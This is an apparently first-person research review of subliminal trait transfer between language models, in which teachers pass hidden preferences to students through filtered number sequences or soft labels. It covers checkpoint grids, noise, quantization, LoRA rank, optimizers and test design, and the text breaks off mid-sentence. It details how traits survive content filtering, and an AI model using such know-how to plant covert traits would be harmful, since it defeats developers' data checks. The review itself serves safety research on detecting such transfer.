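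The comparison suggests that the open part of the signal passes easily between models, while the part that doesn't depend on animal names requires shared weights. But the comparison includes only one cross-model pair, and the models in that pair also differ in size. Words with related meanings, such as the names of other animals, may explain some of the transfer that remained in the same-model pair.

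A developer who trains a student on another model's probabilities therefore can't rely much on a low weight-similarity score to rule out trait transfer. If the teacher's probabilities directly contain a preference, the student may learn it without having compatible weights.

### Why the earlier tests found no transfer

The number-sequence results of Tang and colleagues may not conflict with the failures that Blank and colleagues reported. Excluding the same-model pairs and the Pythia models with a shared initialization, the median gain among successful students was between 0.8 and 3.4 points. A comparison without control students could easily miss an effect of that size, especially since training on numbers alone seems to change some preferences by 5 points or more.

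Most of Tang and colleagues' cross-model student models also failed to beat every control. The Qwen and OLMo experiment covered six combinations of animal and direction. If each had an independent 18% chance of success, all six would fail about 30% of the time. The 18% comes from much smaller models and may not apply there, but the calculation shows why a few failures cannot establish that transfer is impossible.

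Another difference is that Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students for up to 20 passes through the data, compared with two in the standard recipe of Blank and colleagues. The Pythia students often showed the strongest cross-model transfer late in training, when they had also become worse at predicting ordinary text.

The fine-tuned teachers may also have produced a stronger signal than the teachers in Blank and colleagues' main experiments, which used system prompts instead. Of 102 dog-loving teachers based on Pythia-160M, 60 gave "dog" a probability above 99% on the sentence openings that the researchers used to select teachers.

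Tang and colleagues also chose animals that the models were already likely to name. This makes a small increase easier to detect, but it leaves open whether a rarer or more complicated trait would transfer. They did not test harmful behaviour, and their number-sequence experiments between different models used base models with at most about a billion weights. They note, however, that Schrodi and colleagues had already found a few modest cases of cross-model transfer through numbers.

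The experiments suggest that transfer probably does not strictly require shared ancestry, at least in small base models. Independently initialized models would normally have a raw weight similarity close to zero, yet some students initialized independently of their teachers still acquired the teacher's preference. Some transfer can therefore occur when similarity is near zero, although much less than between identical models.

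A few students can also show large effects even when the median is small. When the Pythia teacher and student differed in both initialization and data order, 5% of the students that beat every control gained more than 9.4 points, and one gained 61.1. A developer who trains only one student therefore cannot assume that its gain will be close to the median.

### Transfer through meaningful text

Number sequences contain almost nothing that an unrelated model could interpret as a preference for an animal. Ordinary text contains many more clues, even after a filter has removed the animal's name. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might mention forests and night-time more often, or describe wild birds more warmly. A student that has learned what those words mean could pick up the preference even if it shares no weights with the teacher.

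*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) and *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) report that preferences can pass between model families through filtered natural-language text. Tang and colleagues distinguish both papers from the number experiments because natural language can carry a much richer range of meaning. The two papers show that filtering out explicit references is not enough to stop transfer between families, but they are not evidence that number sequences would have the same effect.

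The steering test that Blank and colleagues developed also gave different results for text and numbers. On ordinary text, steering the Instruct version of OLMo-3-7B reduced its error in predicting its own output by 61.3% and its error in predicting the Think version's output by 57.3%. On number sequences, steering one version helped it predict the other version's output less than its own.

However, steering OLMo did not help it predict ordinary text from Qwen, even though nobody had filtered that text to remove the trait. Shared meaning does not guarantee a positive result in this test, so the test could miss some of what a student would learn from another family's text.

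When a student shares its teacher's base model and trains on ordinary text, a trait could transfer through the text's meaning or through the shared weights, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Training a second student, with independently pretrained weights, on the same text could separate them. If both students gained about as much over their controls, meaning would probably account for most of the transfer. If the student that shares the teacher's base model gained much more, that would point to shared weights, provided the other student could learn equally well from openly biased text.

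## Transfer between checkpoints and altered copies of one model

Separately pretrained models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of distance on hidden trait transfer. Two checkpoints from one pretraining run are easier to compare because they differ only by the training between them. If transfer fades with training distance, a student should pick up less of a teacher's trait when more training separates their checkpoints.

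### The checkpoint grid

Tang and colleagues ran this test on Pythia-160M. They took a checkpoint every 5,000 steps from 75,000 to 130,000, plus the final one at 143,000, and built both teachers and students from each of the 13, giving a grid of 169 pairings. The teachers preferred dogs and wrote filtered number sequences, as in the experiments between separately trained models. For each pairing, they averaged control-adjusted transfer over five ways of fine-tuning the teacher and three random seeds for the student.

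Each pretraining step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all. Checkpoints 5,000 steps apart therefore lie about 10 billion tokens apart, and the span of the whole grid is

68,000 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 143 billion tokens

That is 11 times the further training that produced Chinese-Llama-2 and slightly more than a quarter of what produced Code Llama. The comparison is rough because Pythia-160M is a much smaller model and the kind of text it trained on did not change during training.

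Even when teacher and student started from the same checkpoint, and so at zero distance, transfer depended heavily on which checkpoint it was. Transfer was weak through much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a time that varied from model to model. By the final checkpoint, students gave "dog" an average probability of 73.0%, compared with 1.1% for controls. Fine-tuning gave even the early teachers a nearly perfect preference for dogs, so weak teachers do not explain the weak early transfer.

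Tang and colleagues call a checkpoint early if it comes before this rise and late if it comes after. Transfer between two early checkpoints was weak. When either the teacher or the student came from a late checkpoint, transfer generally increased as the other's checkpoint got later. It was strong only when both checkpoints were late.

The checkpoint at step 85,000 is the clearest counterexample to the pattern of transfer weakening as teacher and student get further apart. Students from later checkpoints developed a stronger preference for dogs when trained on numbers from its teachers than the student from step 85,000 did. The student from step 85,000 learned little from any teacher.

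Transfer also seems to weaken less between checkpoints of one training run than when a model is retrained from the start. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from the same random weights, with the same data order and training software version, but on different hardware. Transfer between the original and this copy was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders.

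### Teacher, student and closeness

To separate the effect of distance from the quality of each checkpoint, Tang and colleagues fitted a formula to the grid. For a teacher from step t and a student from step s, it is

transfer ≈ a_t · b_s + c · exp(−|t − s| / L)

The teacher factor a_t measures how well checkpoint t passes on the preference, and the student factor b_s measures how readily checkpoint s picks it up. Because the two are multiplied, a good teacher has little effect on a student that barely responds. The last term is a bonus for closeness, which equals c when both models start from the same checkpoint, 37% of c when they are L steps apart, and 5% of c when they are 3L steps apart.

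As a hypothetical example, suppose both factors are 0.3 at early checkpoints and 0.8 at late ones, with c = 0.1 and L = 10,000 steps. Two early checkpoints 5,000 steps apart have a predicted transfer of 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. Two late checkpoints 30,000 steps apart have a predicted transfer of 0.64 + 0.005 = 0.645. The late pair's predicted transfer is more than four times as high, even though its checkpoints are six times as far apart.

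Tang and colleagues compared this formula with three simpler ones. One kept the product and dropped the closeness term. Another added the two factors instead of multiplying them. The third assumed that only the earlier of the two checkpoints matters, whichever role it plays. To test each formula, they hid a fifth of the cells, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, then did the same with each remaining fifth. They repeated the whole procedure with five random divisions of the grid.

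The table shows how much of the variation in the hidden cells each formula explained, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The Pythia rows are for dogs and the OLMo rows are for elephants. Each OLMo grid has eight checkpoints per side, from step 30,000 to the end of training at about step 69,000.

| Pretraining run | Product and closeness | Product only | Sum of factors | Earlier checkpoint only |
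|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.704 | 0.881 |
| Same initialization, different data order (data-seed1) | 0.924 | 0.806 | 0.519 | 0.785 |
| Pythia-160M retrained with newer software | 0.910 | 0.790 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| OLMo-1B on Dolma, default seed | 0.952 | 0.890 | 0.535 | 0.764 |
| OLMo-1B on Dolma, large-aux-2 | 0.697 | 0.315 | 0.138 | 0.516 |
| OLMo-1B on Dolma, large-aux-3 | 0.941 | 0.855 | 0.520 | 0.787 |
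| OLMo-1B on DCLM | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.561 | 0.708 |

In Pythia-160M, the two factors alone explain 95% of the variation, and closeness adds about 2 percentage points. In data-seed1, closeness adds about 12 points. The factors can take any value at any checkpoint, so the formula doesn't require them to rise with training. But the fitted factors follow the broad rise visible in the grid, so how far each model had trained mattered more than the gap between the two models.

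The OLMo run called large-aux-2 is an exception, because the product explains less than a third of the variation and even the full formula leaves 30% unexplained. The misfit remained when Tang and colleagues analysed each student seed separately or left out any one way of fine-tuning the teacher, so a single bad batch of runs is unlikely to be the cause. Something about particular pairs of checkpoints, other than their individual quality or the number of steps between them, affected transfer in that run.

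Much of the variation in the table comes from the contrast between late checkpoints and the many weak early ones. Among late checkpoints alone, closeness could account for a much larger share of the remaining differences. Developers usually work with finished models, so I would not conclude from the table that closeness hardly matters.

How quickly the closeness bonus disappears also matters, but the part of the paper that describes the formula gives no values for c or L. If L is tens of thousands of steps, transfer fades gradually as checkpoints move apart. If L is much less than 5,000, the bonus applies almost only when teacher and student start from the same checkpoint, and greater distance doesn't reduce transfer further. A similarity score could track a gradual decline, but it would be of little use if transfer dropped suddenly as soon as the checkpoints differed.

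The number of steps between checkpoints is also an imperfect measure of how much their weights differ. Pythia-160M's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, reached its minimum around step 115,000 and stayed there for the last 28,000 steps. Late checkpoints may therefore differ less in their weights than earlier checkpoints the same number of steps apart. Replacing |t − s| in the formula with the relative Frobenius distance between the two checkpoints could show whether a direct measure of weight change improves the predictions.

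Whatever distance is used, swapping the roles of two checkpoints changes the product's predicted transfer by a_t b_s − a_s b_t but leaves the closeness term unchanged. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict that a preference passes easily from one checkpoint to another but hardly at all in reverse.

### What the two factors depend on

A checkpoint that is good at passing on one preference tends to be good at passing on others. Tang and colleagues modeled transfer as the product of a teacher factor and a student factor. When dogs, cats, lions and pigs shared one set of factors and only the overall strength varied by animal, the product explained 78% to 92% of the variation within each animal's grid. With separate factors for each animal, it explained 93% to 96%. The shared pattern is strong, but a checkpoint's ranking can still change with the trait.

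Part of the teacher factor seems to come from how often the teacher writes each number. As transfer within a checkpoint improved during pretraining, the teachers' choice of first number became more concentrated on a few numbers. Concentration alone was not enough, because transfer also depended on which numbers the teacher wrote most often. When the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the probabilities to other numbers with the same number of digits, transfer at the final checkpoint fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

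They then ran a smaller grid of eight checkpoints with their artificial lists, which keep only a teacher's number frequencies. How much transfer survived depended mainly on the teacher. Averaged over students, the artificial lists produced between 28% and 129% of the original transfer, depending on the teacher's checkpoint. Averaged over teachers, the range was only 76% to 92% for students from step 95,000 onwards. (Results above 100% probably arise because the artificial lists held about ten numbers, while the late teachers' own lists held little more than one.)

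Student checkpoints that responded strongly to the real numbers also responded strongly to the artificial ones, with a rank correlation of 0.976. Teachers from steps 115,000 and 125,000 passed the preference strongly to every student from step 100,000 on, even through artificial lists. Teachers from the final checkpoint were much less effective with artificial lists, although their real numbers worked about as well as those from step 125,000. By the end of training, more of the signal apparently lay in how the numbers related to each other or to the prompt. Transfer between two checkpoints could therefore stay at the same level while the signal behind it changed.

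### Teachers from the start of pretraining

With soft labels, the results are even more clearly lopsided, and transfer appears much earlier in pretraining. Tang and colleagues tested the transfer of a preference for bears, using checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 48,000 and 143,000. They ran 33 grids, three pairing a model with itself and 30 pairing different models.

In every grid, teachers from step 2,000 passed the preference to students from step 8,000 or later. Teachers from those later checkpoints passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000, even though their own preference was stronger. The largest gap, from step 2,000 to step 143,000, is about 296 billion tokens, twice the span of the number-sequence grid. The distance between two checkpoints' weights is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why transfer works in only one.

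Three larger grids, all with Pythia-160M students, began at step 1,000. Teachers from that checkpoint transmitted almost nothing. Teachers thus become able to pass on the preference between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and students become able to pick it up between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

The checkpoints' abilities to teach and to learn also kept shifting afterwards. Within Pythia-160M, teachers from the final checkpoint raised other checkpoints' preference for bears by about 25 percentage points on average, while students from the final checkpoint gained about 15 points from other checkpoints' teachers. The checkpoints at steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000 were better students than teachers.

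Some of this transfer is probably open copying of the word "bear", as in the other soft-label experiments. But the results show that a student can still learn from a much earlier version of itself after a long stretch of further pretraining.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise is a simpler way to alter a model than further training, because the experimenter chooses the exact amount. Hadley and Gultepe replaced each weight matrix W with

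W + σ · std(W) · ε

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and ε is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most that each model could take while still following instructions. In Llama they had to leave the attention weights alone.

If the entries of W average close to zero, σ is also the relative Frobenius distance between the noisy matrix and the original. The corresponding cosine similarities are 0.995 and 0.989, so these changes are small by the measures used for fingerprinting.

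The noise made transfer stronger. Over ten random seeds, the shift in animal preference was 1.9 times as large as before in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe measured this shift relative to the noisy model's own starting preferences, which the noise had changed only slightly.

Hadley and Gultepe used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, so the distance between the two stayed at zero even as both moved away from the original. The experiment therefore doesn't test how transfer changes when the teacher's and student's weights differ. To test that, only the student should receive noise, in increasing amounts, with a control student that has the same noise. Since σ directly sets the distance, this would be one of the easiest ways to plot transfer against weight similarity. Some of the lost transfer might still come from general damage to the student, so the experiment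 would also need Hadley and Gultepe's condition, with matching noise in both models, for comparison.

### Ten generations of students

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue 30,000 number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the filtered output. That student generated the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such chains.

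The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. Even the tenth generation mentioned owls far more often than the original model, which never did so in 300 answers.

In each chain, which Vo and colleagues call a lineage, every student starts from the same original model and trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention weights, so no weights pass from one generation to the next. Any two generations therefore differ by a matrix of rank at most 32 in each attention projection, and a tenth-generation student should be about as similar to the original model as a first-generation one. The trait lost more than half its strength over nine generations, while weight similarity probably hardly changed.

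Here a high similarity score would correctly indicate shared ancestry but would still fail to predict most of the decline in trait transfer. This is probably because copying through sampled numbers loses some of the signal every time, however closely related the models are.

The decline also looks different when measured in the model's activations. Vo and colleagues measured how far each student's activations had shifted in the direction that separates an owl-loving teacher from the original model. For each chain, they took this direction from the other two chains' teachers, so that no chain's result depended on a direction from its own teacher. In the tenth generation, the shift at layer 24 was still 57.5% of the teacher's, although owl mentions had dropped to 21.1%.

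Removing the system prompt widened the gap. None of the 180 answers from tenth-generation students then mentioned an owl, yet the students' activations still showed 26% to 29% of the teacher's shift. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model's activations made that model begin to mention owls, with or without a system prompt. A student whose answers match those of its control may therefore still have acquired something from the teacher. The distance at which transfer appears to stop could depend on whether it is measured in activations or behaviour.

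The chains are not typical, since Vo and colleagues fixed one seed in advance and chose the other two because most of their output passed the filter. Eight teachers, trained identically except for the random seed, all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, teacher and student were as closely related as in the chains that worked, but the teacher mostly answered with words, little training data was left, and the trait did not take hold.

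### Quantization after the student has learned

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Developers often apply it after training to save memory. Vo and colleagues loaded the original model with 4-bit weights throughout, so their results show that hidden transfer can occur when teacher and student have both been quantized in the same way.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested what quantization does to a trait a student has already acquired. They trained two Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students on numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas, and two controls on numbers from a neutral one. They then quantized all four and measured the probability of the answer "panda". For comparison, they trained two more students on text that openly praised pandas, and stopped when the preference was about as strong as in the first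 two students.

The table shows control-adjusted transfer in percentage points, averaged over the two students in each group. HQQ and NF4 are standard quantization methods.

| Weights | Trained on numbers | Trained on open panda text |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, before quantization | 37 | 34 |
| 8-bit, HQQ | 40 | 35 |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 47 | 34 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 11 | 34 |

At 4 bits, the two methods changed the hidden preference in opposite directions, even though their rounding errors were the same size to within 4%. The two quantized versions were therefore at almost the same Frobenius distance from the 16-bit student. To check whether the arrangement of the errors was responsible, Masud and Shefa shuffled the HQQ errors within groups of 64 weights, keeping every magnitude the same. The resulting preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength.

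The result counts against using scores such as PCS or relative Frobenius distance to predict trait transfer, at least for small changes. The same amount of movement in the weights could either nearly remove a hidden trait or strengthen it by half. Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, so a comparison of weights would not show that the student had lost anything it learned. The openly taught preference barely changed, which suggests that traits learned from numbers are unusually fragile.

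Still, this experiment covers only one trait in one model, with two students. It also shows how strongly a trained student expresses a trait, not how well a quantized student can acquire one. To test the effect of weight distance on transfer, researchers would have to quantize the student first and then train it on numbers from an unquantized teacher.

### Alterations that still need a direct test

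A limited search found no experiment of that kind, and none in which an unaltered teacher wrote numbers for a student that had been pruned, heavily fine-tuned or further pretrained on specialist text. Researchers have measured the effects of these alterations on similarity scores in the most detail, so the evidence on similarity hardly overlaps with the evidence on trait transfer. None of the experiments described here pairs a base model with its own chat version, although this must be one of the most common teacher-student pairings in practice.

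Continued pretraining has come closest to being tested. In half of the off-diagonal cells of the checkpoint grid, the student is the teacher's starting model after further pretraining on up to 143 billion tokens. This training generally made the student more receptive. But the extra text came from the same collection as before, and the model was still becoming a better student in general. Llama 2 was already a finished model when later developers trained it on code or mathematics, so that training is less likely to bring the same improvement and could do more damage to shared features.

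A better test could use existing models. A teacher based on Llama-2-7B could generate numbers to train students based on Chinese-Llama-2, Code Llama and the pruned and retrained versions of Sheared-LLaMA, all of which have published similarity scores. Researchers would first have to confirm that Llama-2-7B passes the trait to an unaltered copy of itself. They would also need a control with the same alteration for each altered student.

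They would also need teachers built from the altered models. If the pruned student learns nothing from the Llama-2-7B teacher, pruning might have moved it too far from that teacher, or might have made it a poor student of any teacher, as Pythia-160M was at step 85,000. If it learns readily from a teacher based on its own pruned weights, distance is the more likely explanation. If it fails there too, both explanations remain possible, since the pruned model could also be a poor teacher.

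## How the training recipe changes where transfer appears to stop

When a student fails to pick up a trait even from a teacher built on the same model, the cause may be a poor training recipe, such as the wrong learning rate or too few examples.

Recipes that do work can still disagree about the end point. Suppose transfer falls with training distance d as A·exp(−d/L), where A is the transfer between identical models, and an experiment cannot detect less than m. Transfer then appears to stop at

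d = L ln(A/m)

Consider three training recipes applied with the same models, weights and L, where m is 2 percentage points. If a recipe produces 60 points of transfer between identical models, transfer appears to stop at a distance of 3.4L. If it produces 10 points, transfer appears to stop at 1.6L. If it produces 1 point, no transfer appears at any distance.

### LoRA rank, learning rate and amount of data

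Nief and colleagues varied the rank of their students' LoRA updates from 1 to 512 and also tried full fine-tuning. Teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each student was trained for three passes over 10,000 number sequences at a learning rate of 0.0002. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Untrained model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
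|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, and the best rank depended on the preferred animal. A researcher who tested only rank 128 would have found strong transfer for eagles and apparently none for cats. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues conclude that hidden trait transfer is an artifact of LoRA.

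A reply from the same year disputes this. It used the same Qwen model but tuned the learning rate separately at each rank from 2 to 256, and discarded students that no longer wrote coherent text. The tuning matters because Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, which makes the multiplier α/r in the LoRA formula 1 at every rank. The product BA then sums more terms as the rank grows, so a single learning rate tends to move the weights further at a high rank than at a low one. Low ranks therefore need a higher learning rate.

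With that adjustment, low LoRA ranks transferred the trait with 10,000 examples. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed at every learning rate because they needed more data. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every LoRA rank. Full fine-tuning came close to the same level of transfer when its dataset grew towards a million examples.

Repeating a small dataset did not fully make up for having fewer examples. At high ranks, forty passes through 10,000 examples raised transfer, but not to the level of two passes through 25,800 examples, even though the student processed nearly eight times as many sequences. This is consistent with Schrodi and colleagues' work on decisive tokens, since only new sequences add new decisive tokens. That work does not explain why low ranks need so few examples.

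The measurements of Nief and colleagues therefore hold, but their conclusion does not. Transfer failed at low ranks because of the learning rate, and at high ranks because there was too little data. Tang and colleagues cite the reply to support their finding that full fine-tuning with the usual optimizer produces no transfer from 10,000 examples. A developer who fine-tunes all of a model's weights on a million of another model's outputs could face a risk that a typical 10,000-example experiment would miss.

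### System prompts

The student's system prompt during training and testing can matter as much as the rank. Nief and colleagues trained students with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and then removed it for the test. At rank 32, wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. At rank 64, owl answers fell from 21.4% to 1.0%, slightly below the untrained model's rate.

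They also varied the prompt while keeping training and testing the same. The next table gives the highest percentage at any rank for three of the prompts. The gibberish prompt consists of nonsense sentences about ceiling fans and carburettors.

| Animal | Default Qwen prompt | Same prompt naming Claude | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 39.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Wolf | 50.4 | 75.8 | 10.8 |
| Eagle | 71.9 | 14.9 | 46.2 |
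| Owl | 21.4 | 41.9 | 22.0 |

Changing the name and developer in one sentence roughly doubled the owl result and almost eliminated the cat result. A prompt that named ChatGPT had an even more uneven effect, with wolf answers reaching 97.9% while cat and owl answers never exceeded 1.5%. Some of these differences may not come from transfer, because an untrained model's preferences also vary with the prompt. Nief and colleagues give one starting rate per animal, not one for each prompt.

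The student seems to tie what it learns to words that appear in every training example. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the cat and eagle preferences remained. The preferences disappeared when they applied it everywhere except that word.

This can confound comparisons between models made from the same base. A chatbot and a mathematics model, for example, may use different system prompts and chat formats. If a researcher trains and tests each student in its own default format, both the format and the distance between the weights change, and either could explain a drop in transfer. Removing the format doesn't solve the problem, because Qwen students lost the effect without their chat format, even though the Pythia base models, which never had one, learned preferences from plain text.

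### The optimizer

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam and its variant AdamW also divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so a weight with small gradients still moves.

Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. For the cat preference, they also adjusted the learning rate until plain gradient descent reached about the same training loss as Adam, but the preference still did not transfer. They attribute the failure to a small share of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which outweigh the weak but consistent push towards the trait. When they froze the tenth of the parameters that Adam had slowed down the most and gave all the others the same scale, transfer returned, so it depends on limiting the largest gradients rather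 than on Adam's individual scale for each parameter.

Nief and colleagues, however, found about as much transfer with plain gradient descent as with AdamW, also in Qwen2.5-7B. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same settings, and the disagreement is unresolved.

Tang and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on Pythia-160M. They used one teacher that preferred dogs and one that preferred lions, and trained every student for 20 passes through the same 10,000 sequences. They searched over learning rates separately for each combination of optimizer and fine-tuning method, and paired each student with a control that had the same settings and random seed.

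| Student training | AdamW | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | Transfer for both animals | At least as strong, at a learning rate several hundred times higher |
| Full fine-tuning | None at any of eight learning rates | Transfer for both animals, weaker than with LoRA, especially for lions |

The higher learning rate makes sense because plain gradient descent, unlike AdamW, does not divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients produce small steps. A researcher who reused AdamW's learning rate would barely change the student and would see no transfer.

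AdamW's failure under full fine-tuning is harder to explain. At one of the learning rates tested, AdamW damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text at least as much as gradient descent did when it transferred the trait, so the student had changed. Tang and colleagues also note that Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer with Adam and full fine-tuning when a steering vector gave the teacher its bias. The outcome may therefore depend on the teacher as well as the optimizer and the amount of data.

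The successful students in this comparison were badly damaged too. Their average loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, more than that of their controls. A rise of 1 nat means the student gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability on average, and a rise of 4 nats means about 55 times less. These runs show that transfer is possible with plain gradient descent and with full fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence of how much would occur in a usable model.

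### Traits and teachers

Some traits do not transfer even at zero distance. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference usually transferred if the teacher's steering vector could produce it in an untrained model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering Qwen never produced the preference, and students never acquired it. Across all 16, the correlation between steering and transfer was 0.75.

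Before training any students, a researcher could use this test to rule out traits that have no chance of transferring, but would still need a same-model control. Steering produced a strong preference for peacocks, yet students showed no such preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, they named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

Teachers of the same trait can also differ widely in how strongly they pass it on. Tang and colleagues used the same recipe to train Pythia-160M students on numbers from 102 teachers that preferred dogs. Even among the 60 teachers whose own preference was almost total, the students' probabilities of naming a dog ranged from 3.6% to 96.8%. Every student started from its teacher's base model, so differences in ancestry or starting weights cannot explain any of the spread.

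The teachers that work best on their own base model may not work best on more distant models. When the same 102 teachers supplied numbers to six related Pythia models, the strength of a teacher's own preference explained between 12% and 44% of the variation in student rankings, compared with 74% when students shared the teacher's base model. Adding how well each teacher had worked on its own base model explained at most another 3.4 percentage points. A study that picks one teacher for its same-model results and uses it on every more distant model could therefore underestimate how far the trait can transfer.

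### Length of training

Nief and colleagues updated their students' weights about 455 times, going by their batch size and number of passes, while Tang and colleagues made 25,000 updates in their optimizer comparison. Tang and colleagues found that same-model transfer can peak early and then decline as training continues, and that whether same-model or cross-model transfer is stronger can change during a student's training.

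Such a reversal undermines the simple formula at the start of this section, in which the recipe affects only A. If a close pair peaks early while a distant pair is still improving, a single late measurement could make transfer appear to grow with distance. The rankings may be more stable in other respects, since the stronger direction between two models generally stayed stronger throughout.

The training data can change when transfer appears to stop, even when the models stay the same. In two OLMo-1B setups, Tang and colleagues trained students on their artificial lists, which keep only the frequencies of a teacher's numbers. Transfer peaked after three to five passes through the data and fell towards the control level by the eighth to tenth. When students trained on the teacher's real numbers, transfer levelled off instead of falling.

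The way a researcher measures the trait can also hide when it starts to transfer. In the reply to Nief and colleagues, one fully fine-tuned student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave the word had been rising from the start. Text generators are often set to sample only from the most likely tokens, so a word can become several times more probable and still never appear in an answer. A researcher who only samples answers could therefore easily miss weak transfer between distant models.

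### Soft labels

Tang and colleagues found that soft-label distillation needed fewer training steps than training on number sequences. Their main soft-label experiments used a single pass of 625 updates. In a related test, repeating a few hundred distinct texts many times produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. Repetition worked far less well for high-rank students trained on number sequences.

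The loss function also affects transfer. Transfer was strongest when the student learned from only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens at each position, rather than from the whole vocabulary. The way the teacher acquired its preference matters too. When Tang and colleagues moved the sentences about bears from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher's preference for bears was about as strong as before, but substantially less of it transferred to the student. Rewriting the sentences in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened transfer.

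A pair of models could therefore show no transfer through 10,000 number sequences but clear transfer through soft labels, although much of the soft-label effect may come from openly copying the animal's name.

### Requirements for a fair null result

A fair test starts with a recipe that produces clear transfer at zero distance, where the student is identical to the teacher's base model. It then searches for a new recipe at every greater distance, because the original may not suit a pruned or retrained student. The search should cover at least the learning rate, the LoRA rank and the number of distinct examples, as well as full fine-tuning if developers are likely to use it.

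Searching for the best recipe can exaggerate transfer, because the best of many results is partly luck. If a trait does not transfer and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of eight learning rates will show an apparent gain of about 1.4 points on average. The researcher should therefore choose the recipe with one set of students and measure transfer with new ones. Control students need the same settings as the students they are compared with, including the base model, prompts and number of updates.

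The untrained model is a poor substitute for these trait-free controls because training on trait-free numbers can itself change a model's answers. Tang and colleagues trained one Pythia model under 56 settings on numbers from another that had no preference. The trained model's probability of naming a dog fell from 0.82% to a median of 0.43%, or 0.64% when the prompts used to generate the numbers contained fewer examples. A student at 0.82% would therefore look unaffected beside the untrained model, yet it would have gained between 0.18 and 0.39 percentage points over its control. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, cat answers fell from 9.5% to between 1% and 2% at the highest ranks. Without trait-free controls at those ranks, slight transfer could have gone unnoticed.

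A test needs several traits because any one may be a poor match for the training recipe or the system prompt. Each trait should transfer clearly between identical models, since otherwise its failure to transfer between different models can't be interpreted. Each trait also needs several teachers. Measuring students at several points during training would show whether a student that lacks the trait has not yet picked it up or has already lost it.

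The test also needs a limit on damage to the student, fixed in advance. A broken model may name an animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher, or fail to name one because it can no longer answer. The choice of limit can decide the result. Tang and colleagues excluded students from their soft-label tests with a restricted set of tokens if perplexity on ordinary text exceeded five times that of the untrained model (a rise of about 1.6 nats in loss). In the optimizer comparison, they counted students as degraded only if they predicted text no better than a model that uses only token frequencies. The stricter limit would have excluded some of the successful students trained with plain gradient descent, and could have moved the apparent end point closer.

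Finally, a test that finds no transfer must include enough students to rule out rare successes. If none of 10 independent students beats its controls, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 students with no successes. Even that result would show only that transfer is rare or too small to detect at that distance, for the traits, amounts of data and training methods tested.

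## Whether a similarity score predicts transfer

Few published studies report both a weight distance and an amount of hidden trait transfer for the same two models. The best exception resulted from a fault in the PolyPythias, a set of released models. Tang and colleagues wanted models that shared Pythia-160M's data order but had different random starting weights, and three of the PolyPythias, called the weight-seed models, seemed to qualify. When the researchers compared the checkpoints, they found that all three had Pythia-160M's starting weights as well as its data order.

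### Three models with the same start

At step 0, each weight-seed model's random weights were at a relative Frobenius distance of about √2 from Pythia-160M's, as expected for independent initializations. By step 1, the weights matched Pythia-160M's exactly, so something had apparently reset them.

To confirm that the finished models had grown from the reset weights, Tang and colleagues looked at the padding rows of the embedding matrix. These rows belong to token numbers that never occur in the training text, so they receive no gradient. Only weight decay changes them, by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. If η_k is the learning rate at step k and λ the strength of the decay, a padding row r ends up as

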